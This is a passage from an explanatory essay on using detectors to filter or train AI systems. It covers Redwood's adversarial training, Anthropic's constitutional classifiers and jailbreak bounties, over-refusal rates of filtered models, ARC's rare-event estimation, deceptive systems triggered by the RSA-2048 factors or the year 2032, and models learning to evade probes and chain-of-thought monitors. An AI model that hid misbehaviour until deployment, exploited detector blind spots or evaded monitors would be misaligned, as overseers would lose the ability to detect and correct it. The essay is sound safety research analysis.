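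dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, without becoming more robust to anything else. The post did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general, because the team had used small models, retrained them rarely and collected mostly borderline injuries. A commenter, Quintin Pope, found that GPT-3, a much larger model, recognised the gruesome example when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since his team had found the example by attacking a different model. What mattered was how easily the same tools could find failures in the new one.

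In hindsight, dmz also thought the task was a poor model of the catastrophes that worry Redwood. The classifier could fail by accident, by not understanding that a sentence implied an injury. By contrast, hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings takes great skill, so a system can avoid doing it by not trying. This is encouraging for training M to behave well, but less so for relying on a filter, because C has to recognise a skilful attack.

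### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has since developed filters for its widely used Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The researchers were mainly concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's request. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

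Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report seemed successful at first because of an error in the surrounding software, which kept delivering text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. That error would have let flagged text through even if an oracle had replaced the classifier.

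The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for real use. A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, it had not faced the thousands of hours of human attack that the prototype withstood.

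Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came much closer to achieving both. They first judged each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless out of context. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious failures, but it used 50% more compute than the older design. To reduce the compute, they then had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

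In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model already computes that activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the output is blocked. In their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

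| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the older design added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as the revised 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1%. The progress on refusals is less clear. The final design's refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% in this comparison, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

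The evidence that the final version is the most robust is also weak. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. A second serious failure would have doubled its failure rate to about 0.010 per thousand attempts, higher than the rate for either intermediate design. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

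These results weaken the objection about cost, at least for harms that a small classifier can recognise. They don't cover the cost of checking whether a new alloy or a dam design will prove disastrous in thirty years. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a billion queries would produce 500,000 refusals. Even if every refusal were a mistake, that would be half as many false alarms as in the worked example. The attack tests don't measure the true positive rate on real traffic, because they measure how often determined people succeed rather than what share of all harmful requests gets through.

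Anthropic accepted many more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, automated checks ran on every request, and requests about biology or cybersecurity fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company had prioritized robustness when tuning the checks and warned that harmless work would sometimes trigger them. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions would fall back. It also reported a complaint from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz that standard cancer terminology triggered the checks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reported that a journalist triggered them by asking "What is protein?", although Fable 5 soon answered the question normally.

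False alarms do more harm here than they did in Redwood's story task. When the question itself triggers the filter, resampling the answer does not help, and the user gets only the fallback. A weaker model can answer a question about protein well, but it is not enough for users who need the stronger one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported that outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

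In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still blocked fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. By September, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

### A theoretical limit on filters

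*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if its assumptions are correct, no efficient filter works for every possible model. For some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. And for any model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can distinguish them from the first model's outputs.

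Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set, large amount of computation to solve. Both also concern filters without access to the model's internals. The result about outputs further assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), describes this measure as something like nature's verdict on an output's long-term effects.

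Because of that last assumption, the result does not apply to an oracle, which already has the information that the filter in the theorem lacks. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to construct if harm is easy to determine. Their result suggests that no practical detector could be an oracle for every model. That is a reason to doubt the Accuracy premise, but not to doubt that blocking would work if developers had an oracle.

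Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. That is true if safety means a guarantee covering every possible model, but the theorems do not show that filters must fail on any model people have built. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

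The 2026 version adds some small experiments. Two openly available filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, respectively. This shows that both were weak, but filters can be weak for much more ordinary reasons than the ones in the theorems. The paper also recommends giving auditors access to the internals of the models they examine. Anthropic's probe already has that access, so the theorems don't apply to it, but this doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed where an external filter fails.

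## Training with a perfect detector, and failures that never come up in training

Suppose that C is an oracle, so its verdicts are always right, but that developers can consult it only during training. Once M is in use, nothing checks its outputs, so training has to make M safe on every input it will ever receive. But training can use only C's verdicts on outputs that M produces during training.

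### Searching every environment

In Christiano's 2016 model, an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each ordinary episode, but one catastrophic transcript in a real episode means the whole method has failed. Before each episode, developers can show the oracle as many imagined transcripts as they like.

Christiano describes a way to "harden" any learning algorithm. Before each real episode, developers do the following:

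1. Run A in every possible environment and show the oracle each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1, let A learn from it, and go back to step 1.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, start the real episode.

For the engineering assistant, an environment would be a project description and the results of every test and simulation the assistant might order. If A makes some choices at random, the random numbers can count as part of the environment, so the search covers them too. Developers repeat the search before every episode because A also learns from real episodes, which could introduce new failures.

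Once the search finds nothing, A's next episode cannot be catastrophic, because the real environment is one of those the developers have already tried. This guarantee doesn't depend on A's motives or on A behaving well in situations outside its training.

The search might never reach that point if A kept replacing one failure with another. Christiano notes that this cannot go on forever if A is a competent learner, and a rough version of the argument is short. Suppose "competent" means that A's total reward never falls more than R points behind that of the best policy that avoids catastrophe. A catastrophic transcript earns A −1, where the safe policy would have earned at least 0, so A falls at least one point further behind each time. A can gain ground only in real episodes, and by at most one point in each. After n real episodes and k catastrophic transcripts, A is therefore at least k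 − n points behind, which gives

k − n ≤ R, or k ≤ R + n.

So step 2 can happen only a limited number of times. Guarantees of this kind normally allow a learner a few mistakes, so they don't help when even one is unacceptable. Christiano's procedure avoids this problem by having the catastrophic mistakes happen in imagined environments.

The problem is the size of the search. If A makes 100 yes-or-no observations in an episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations, or about 10³⁰. Trying a billion sequences per second would take about 40 trillion years, and each further observation would double that time. A project description contains far more than 100 bits of information.

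### A game instead of a search

Christiano's practical substitute is a form of adversarial training in which A plays a game against an adversary, B. They take turns, with A choosing actions and B choosing what A observes. B wins if the transcript is catastrophic, in which case A learns from it with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1. When B loses, it gets −1. Once B has lost a fixed number of games in a row, A goes on to a real episode.

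The hope is that if B cannot cause a catastrophe, nothing in the real world can either. But B may lose every game because A is safe or because B plays badly, and the record of games would look the same either way. B may also have trouble improving, because if catastrophes are very rare, it gets −1 for every game, and those rewards don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. Christiano himself saw serious problems with the game and did not think it could work on its own.

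The Alignment Research Center lists several ways a system could pass adversarial training and still cause a catastrophe. Ordinary users might stumble on inputs the adversary never considered. Malicious users might search for such inputs harder, and with more resources, than the adversary did. And the system might avoid bad behaviour whenever it suspects it is in training.

### Ten thousand clean trials

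Rare failures are hard to find even without malice. Suppose developers run 10,000 trials on inputs like those M will receive in use, and C flags nothing. If M's failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so developers can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that r is below that level.

If r is one in a million, 10,000 trials have about a 1% chance of producing a failure. Otherwise, developers have nothing to penalise, and a billion uses of M would then cause about 1,000 catastrophes. For a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a billion uses, r would have to be about one in 100 billion. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take 300 billion trials without a failure, or 300 for every use.

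Current language models have failures that show up only after many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B did best of the five, but its figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

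Another model judged these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on about 63% of the requests, because each request gets 10,000 answers and a single flagged answer counts as a failure. A perfect detector would avoid these errors, but someone would still have to generate all the answers.

Small changes in wording also greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of that request. Thousands of clean trials on one wording may therefore be poor evidence of how a model will respond to another.

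### A system that waits

The failures described so far could all be accidents. Deceptive alignment is harder to deal with, because the system behaves well in training so that it can act on harmful aims later. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how this might happen. A model could learn from its input what its training rewards before training has made it care about those things. It would then have a reason to act as though it already cared, because training would be less likely to change its real aims if it did.

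A deceptive system that cannot tell training from real use could still misbehave at random. If it did so once in a million outputs, it would have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without misbehaving.

If the system can recognise real use, counting successful trials no longer gives even that limited assurance, because the trials don't resemble the occasions that matter. Christiano's best-known example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. He imagines a system that behaves well until it sees those primes and badly from then on. The system can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers, but neither the developers nor their adversary can produce the correct pair in advance.

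Even an adversary that understands exactly what the system is doing cannot write the input that would set it off. C would flag the output, but training never produces that output. Years later someone may factor the number, and the system will act. An exhaustive search would have caught this failure, since one of the environments contains the number's prime factors. A filter would also catch it, because C would still be running when the factors appeared.

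A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggested strengthening the adversary by letting it edit the model, so that "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" became "do bad". The commenter acknowledged that this might wrongly incriminate an aligned model that had learned to predict a misaligned opponent. A reply pointed out that a misaligned model could also hide the condition in such a tangled form that no small edit would trigger the bad behavior.

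It is also not enough to show that the system would do harm under some condition, because the condition might be impossible to meet. Asking the adversary to prove that the condition can be met doesn't always help. For example, a system could do harm only when it receives an input whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does.

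The RSA example is contrived, as the post acknowledges, but a system could wait for something much more ordinary. In a 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably notice other details that didn't fit.

### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

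ARC's plan to estimate how often M would trigger C, and then train M to lower the estimate, does not require anyone to find an input on which M fails. Developers choose a distribution D, which says how likely each input is, and estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D.

If D is broad enough, it may include the dangerous input even though nobody could identify it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests a D "wide enough" to assign at least a tiny probability to any input that M might receive in use.

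Hilton applied this to the 2032 example. Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they could randomise the name and every other detail they can't predict. Nearly all the resulting articles would look fake, and testers would almost certainly never draw one of the few that might be convincing. But suppose M has one neuron that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and M turns harmful when all three fire. With a method that could find this structure inside M, testers could detect the risk without ever generating a convincing article.

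In an example from the Alignment Research Center, C flags an action only if it is too large in 20 separate respects at once, and each respect depends on a different feature of M that is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

Estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) mentions a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how often that hash would appear.

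Real networks are much harder to analyse. ARC's simplest scheme models a network one layer at a time, and ARC considers it fundamentally flawed. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the second computes the same answer again and checks that the two agree. The answers always agree, but a method that hasn't kept the information about how the first was computed will treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

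ARC also accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard, and computer scientists expect no efficient method to solve every case of such a problem. It hopes instead for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate harm. If M sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe, training must have produced that tendency, and ARC hopes that an estimate built up alongside training could account for it.

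### What the experiments found

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They measured each token's true probability by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight categories, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually never produce the chosen token.

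One kind of method was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common. It corrects for the change by weighting each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) is its new one. An input that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much.

ARC was more interested in activation extrapolation, which tries to predict rare outputs from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of the two versions recorded that activity just before the model's final step and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real records into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the chosen token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

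The scores below are average errors, so lower is better and a perfect estimate would score 0. An estimate ten times too low would score 6.7, and one ten times too high would score 1.4.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining records | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
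| Importance sampling, changing each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, taking tokens together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, which beat plain sampling. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, it improved but still did worse than importance sampling, so they blamed the assumption of independence. Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods.

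That result matters because importance sampling has to find inputs on which the model fails. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, and it would miss the system that fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Extrapolation might catch that system, but so far it has been tested only in very simple cases. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, while the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or plans carried out in the world.

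Later work makes the comparison less clear. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which developers of a real system would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoided this adjustment by using a score that can handle estimates of zero. Methods that searched for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

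Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches among patterns of internal activity instead of inputs. It keeps the patterns closest to producing the chosen token, varies them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the right bias for an audit of catastrophic risk, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

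Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer to a given request by using importance sampling on larger models, of around one to fourteen billion parameters. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is a thousand times less likely to come from the original. The original's risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would include about 50 harmful ones, while a sample of 500 from the original would have only a 5% chance of including any.

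In tests, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so it could give developers many more failures to train on. But it would not expose a system that was waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 before doing harm. Such a system's chance of doing harm on a request without those factors really is close to zero, so an accurate estimate would be too.

### Matolcsi's doubts

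Matolcsi finds it promising to have an attacker look for dangerous distributions instead of dangerous inputs, and he thinks research with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful. But he has four worries about the full version of ARC's plan.

The most serious problem is that nobody may be able to make the estimates. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random dictionary words, to write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you". A huge number of stories could end that way, and he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

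Multiplying the probabilities of separate features can also give a very inaccurate estimate. In another of his examples, a model does harm when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If the three are independent, they occur together in about 8 prompts out of a trillion. If they always occur together, they do so in 2 prompts out of 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The true probability depends on what people type, and M's network may contain no information about that. ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi thinks this is reasonable, but says that after a year at ARC he still cannot explain exactly what it means.

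Choosing the distributions may be just as hard. The attacker has to describe a large set of realistic inputs and suspect that M would misbehave on at least one of them, without being able to identify a single case. In Hilton's example, the testers would have to think to make the articles look like they came from the future.

Matolcsi also worries that training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. A perfect C does not remove this danger, because training would depend on an estimate of how often M triggers C, and that estimate could still be wrong.

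His last worry is RSA-2048. Any distribution that developers could sample from would give the correct primes a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to distinguish from noise in training. Hilton's talk suggests that developers might get round this by defining a distribution indirectly, for example as all the inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. They could similarly ask about inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048 without knowing those factors. They would then need a method for analysing inputs nobody can produce, and they would have to know which puzzle M had chosen.

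ARC concedes that its existing ideas would miss a trigger that the testers did not know about. It hopes that future estimates will include all the information M contains about the inputs it will receive. Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution. By late 2025, Hilton's team had moved on to theoretical work with simpler networks, and they hope to show that analysing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

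### What the oracle contributes

On AXRP, Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing alignment into two main problems: overseeing a system's outputs well enough to train it, and avoiding catastrophes. An oracle would solve the part of the first problem that concerns catastrophes. Developers would know that every failure they found was real, and training could not teach M to exploit C's mistakes, because C would make none.

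That would be very valuable for accidental failures. If M learns from one case of a poisonous sealant to be more careful with chemicals in general, it may avoid thousands of other mistakes that never came up in training. Developers couldn't be sure that M had learned this, but each correct verdict would give it a chance to learn it.

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that a deceptively aligned system could instead learn from the same penalties to misbehave only on the kinds of input that testers don't try. Improving C would not help, since C is already perfect. Developers would need a better way to find or estimate the failures that training misses, or enough computing power to keep C running after training ends.

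## Training with an imperfect detector, and why its blind spots are selected

A real detector makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. If C misses some kind of harmful proposal, M can earn more reward by making more proposals of that kind, and the increase in reward looks the same as one from a real improvement. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to use as a filter and still be unsafe to train on.

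### When misbehaviour pays

Suppose developers reward the engineering assistant for cheap designs that pass their tests, and misbehaviour means hiding a danger to save money. A dangerous design earns a if C misses it and −c if C catches it, while an honest design earns b. If C's true positive rate is t, misbehaviour earns on average

(1 − t)a − tc

This is more than b whenever

t < (a − b) / (a + c)

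With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. If C catches half of the dangerous designs, they earn 0.5 on average and training favours honesty. If it catches a quarter, they earn 1.25 and training favours hiding the danger. By this calculation, even a mediocre detector would be enough to make training favour honesty.

False alarms raise the threshold. If C wrongly flags 10% of honest designs, the average reward for honesty falls to 0.8, and C has to catch 40% of the dangerous designs to compensate.

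A bigger penalty lowers the threshold. If C catches a trick only one time in ten, any penalty above 8 makes the trick unprofitable, as long as C never flags honest work. But if C also flags one honest design in ten, then with a penalty of 8 an honest design earns 0.1 on average and the trick earns 1. With a penalty above 9, honest designs earn less than zero on average, so M would earn more by handing in a blank page. A penalty can make the trick earn less than honest work only if C flags the trick more often than it flags honest work.

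### How a 90% detector becomes a 10% detector

The formula treats misbehaviour as a single thing with a single true positive rate. Suppose instead that 94% of M's dangerous designs have walls that are too thin, and C catches 95% of those. The other 6% use a cheap concrete that crumbles after thirty years, and C catches only 10% of them. The average true positive rate is

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.899

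or about 90%. A typical dangerous design earns about −0.7, so developers who looked only at the average would conclude that misbehaviour doesn't pay. But crumbling concrete earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, compared with 1 for an honest design.

Suppose 10% of M's designs are dangerous at the start and C raises no false alarms. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of design by eʳ, where r is that kind's average reward, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to one.

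| Rounds of training | Dangerous designs | Share of those that C catches | Designs that C flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 57% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 8.8% |

At first the training works. The thin walls almost disappear, and the share of dangerous designs falls by more than two thirds. But the number of flags falls eighteenfold, so C's flags greatly overstate M's improvement. After ten rounds C flags about as many designs as it did at the start, although nearly nine times as many are dangerous. If C had been used only as a filter, it would have gone on catching 90% of the dangerous designs.

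This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. The 90% depended on both C and the designs M happened to produce before training, and training changed those designs.

This can happen without M having any knowledge of C or any intent to deceive. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Training for capability keeps producing new bad behaviours, training against the detector removes those it catches, and after many rounds the ones left are those it misses. The post contrasts this with training against a detector only once. It also proposes that a company that trains this way run its evaluations on the earlier version of the model and make that version as widely available as the new one.

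The process depends on C's mistakes having a pattern. If C missed a random 10% of every kind of dangerous design, every kind would earn −0.7 and M would gain nothing by switching between them. Real mistakes are rarely that random. *AGI Ruin* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns from their ratings learns the errors too. C may not reliably catch even thin walls. If the 5% it misses have something in common, such as an unusual way of drawing the cross-section, M can learn to draw all its walls that way.

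### Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Nanda

Yudkowsky's essay also contains the best-known short statement of the problem. He writes that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, and concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Both effects appear in the table, where the thin walls disappear and the bad concrete spreads. He does not say here which effect will be larger, and in the table that depends on how long training goes on. He is also pessimistic about using a detector only to find out what is wrong because, he writes, knowing that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build a stronger one that isn't.

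*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a rule that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in 2025 to address this worry. Under the rule, developers train an AI only on its final output, not on an analysis of how it arrived at that output. Mowshowitz calls training on the analysis "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need the analysis to learn what the AI is up to.

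His rule would allow developers to train M against C if C looks only at finished designs. It would forbid this if C reads M's internal activity or written reasoning, as C may have to if M is much more capable than its judges. The payoff argument applies in both cases, because training rewards M equally for exploiting a blind spot whatever C reads. The rule protects the developers' ability to find out afterwards whether training went wrong.

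Neel Nanda, who has worked on training with model internals, sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, he argues that all training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are safe. Developers might also learn things from internals that they can't learn from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

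Nanda also explains why training against a flawed detector might work. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, tends to take the path of least resistance. C has to be very robust if M can do well only by evading it, but much less so if M also has an acceptable way to do well, because C then only has to make evasion the less attractive option. The payoff formula supports this. If an honest design earned 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. Crumbling concrete would still earn 1.7, which is less than the honest design would earn, even though C catches only a tenth of it. Developers can therefore use a less robust C if they give M tasks that it can do well honestly.

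Nanda takes seriously the opposing worry that training against interpretability tools could ruin audits that rely on them. He is less concerned about training against a fixed probe, because developers can probably train a new probe that works afterward. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps, M may end up with nothing inside it that any probe can easily read, although he expects that retraining would also make the method more effective. He adds that nobody has yet shown that interpretability is good enough for auditing, and that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He wants more research, and doesn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would do more good than harm.

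It is unsettled how much it matters whether developers differentiate through the detector during training. If they do, and C's score is part of the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the calculation shows how to change M's internal activity to lower the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, C's verdict is only a number attached to an output that M has already produced. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard reinforcement learning methods put no direct pressure on a model's internal activity to fool a probe. These methods can still make outputs that escape the probe more common, which was all the concrete example needed. A commenter under Nanda's post suspected that reinforcement learning was worse, because a model that learned to evade one probe might evade many others. Nanda replied that he would rather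 do the research.

### Discarding models instead of correcting them

In 2025 Matt MacDermott used a short calculation to argue that testing models with a detector is very different from training them against it. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, but 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned one. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test will produce a misaligned model that passes.

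If developers add a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects about a 10% chance that the resulting model is aligned. This is the same as with no test, because training would turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones. He admits that this is a judgement about what gradient descent would do and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Suppose instead that they run the test only after training, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This figure does follow mathematically, because the test doesn't influence how each model turns out.

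MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and she probably finds a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say it in French. The first passer-by looks up the translation, so Bob's test picks them whether or not they speak French.

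A 50% chance of misalignment is still far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Only 18 models in 100 pass, so developers would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does.

One commenter objected that training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying ideas until one passes will then always end up with a model, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. The reply was that testing matters when some ideas work and others don't, and that some ideas will probably fail even if alignment is fairly easy. If every idea worked, two in a row would fail the test only 1% of the time, so developers who saw two failures should suspect that their whole list is bad, though this helps only if they are willing to stop.

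The test may also be much weaker than MacDermott assumed, and aligned models may be much rarer. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott agreed that things look bleak if aligned models are extremely rare or good tests are very hard to build. He was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment must either pause or train against the detector.

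Several independent tests could make up for the weakness of each. With a 1% base rate, a model that passed three independent tests as good as MacDermott's original one would have an 88% chance of being aligned. But developers would need about 120 training runs on average to get a model that passed all three. If the tests shared a blind spot, the 88% would be wrong too.

### From a term in the loss to a held-out alarm

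Real developers try variations on training ideas that have scored well, rather than picking ideas at random, and they usually want the highest score they can get. This gives the detector some influence over the next model, so repeated testing is a weak form of training. MacDermott acknowledged this but said that overfitting to a test used this way is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective.

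How much a detector influences a model depends heavily on how developers use it. If it supplies a term in the loss, it may produce millions of verdicts, each of which adjusts the weights. If developers use it to compare finished models, it produces perhaps one score per training run, and people decide what to change. They can weaken its influence further by finding out why a model failed and fixing the cause. For example, if M recommended bad concrete because its training data included a supplier's false claims, they could remove those claims without giving M any information about C.

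At the far end, developers keep C out of training and use it only as an alarm. If it goes off, they stop, and they may give up on that way of building AI. If they instead keep trying until it stays silent, they still select for its blind spots, but very slowly. The benefits also come more slowly, because the alarm improves M only through the decisions people make when it goes off.

One suggestion for developers with several detectors is to train on almost none of them, use some to compare models, and reserve the best for the alarm. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly calls for keeping some measures that are uncorrelated with the training signals available for checking. They need to be uncorrelated because two detectors might miss the same things from the start, or training against one might degrade the other. In the example, a second detector that also missed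 slow-acting harm would pass the crumbling concrete even if developers had never trained against that detector.

According to the post, probes that read a model's internal activity are easier to hold out of training than monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers can train new probes on different data or on other layers of the network. If training moves some of the reasoning from the text into the internal activity, no monitor that reads only the text will find it.

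Keeping a detector out of training also requires care. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. A plan that relies on keeping the detector out of training therefore requires developers to know exactly what their training system has access to.

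### Limiting how far training can go

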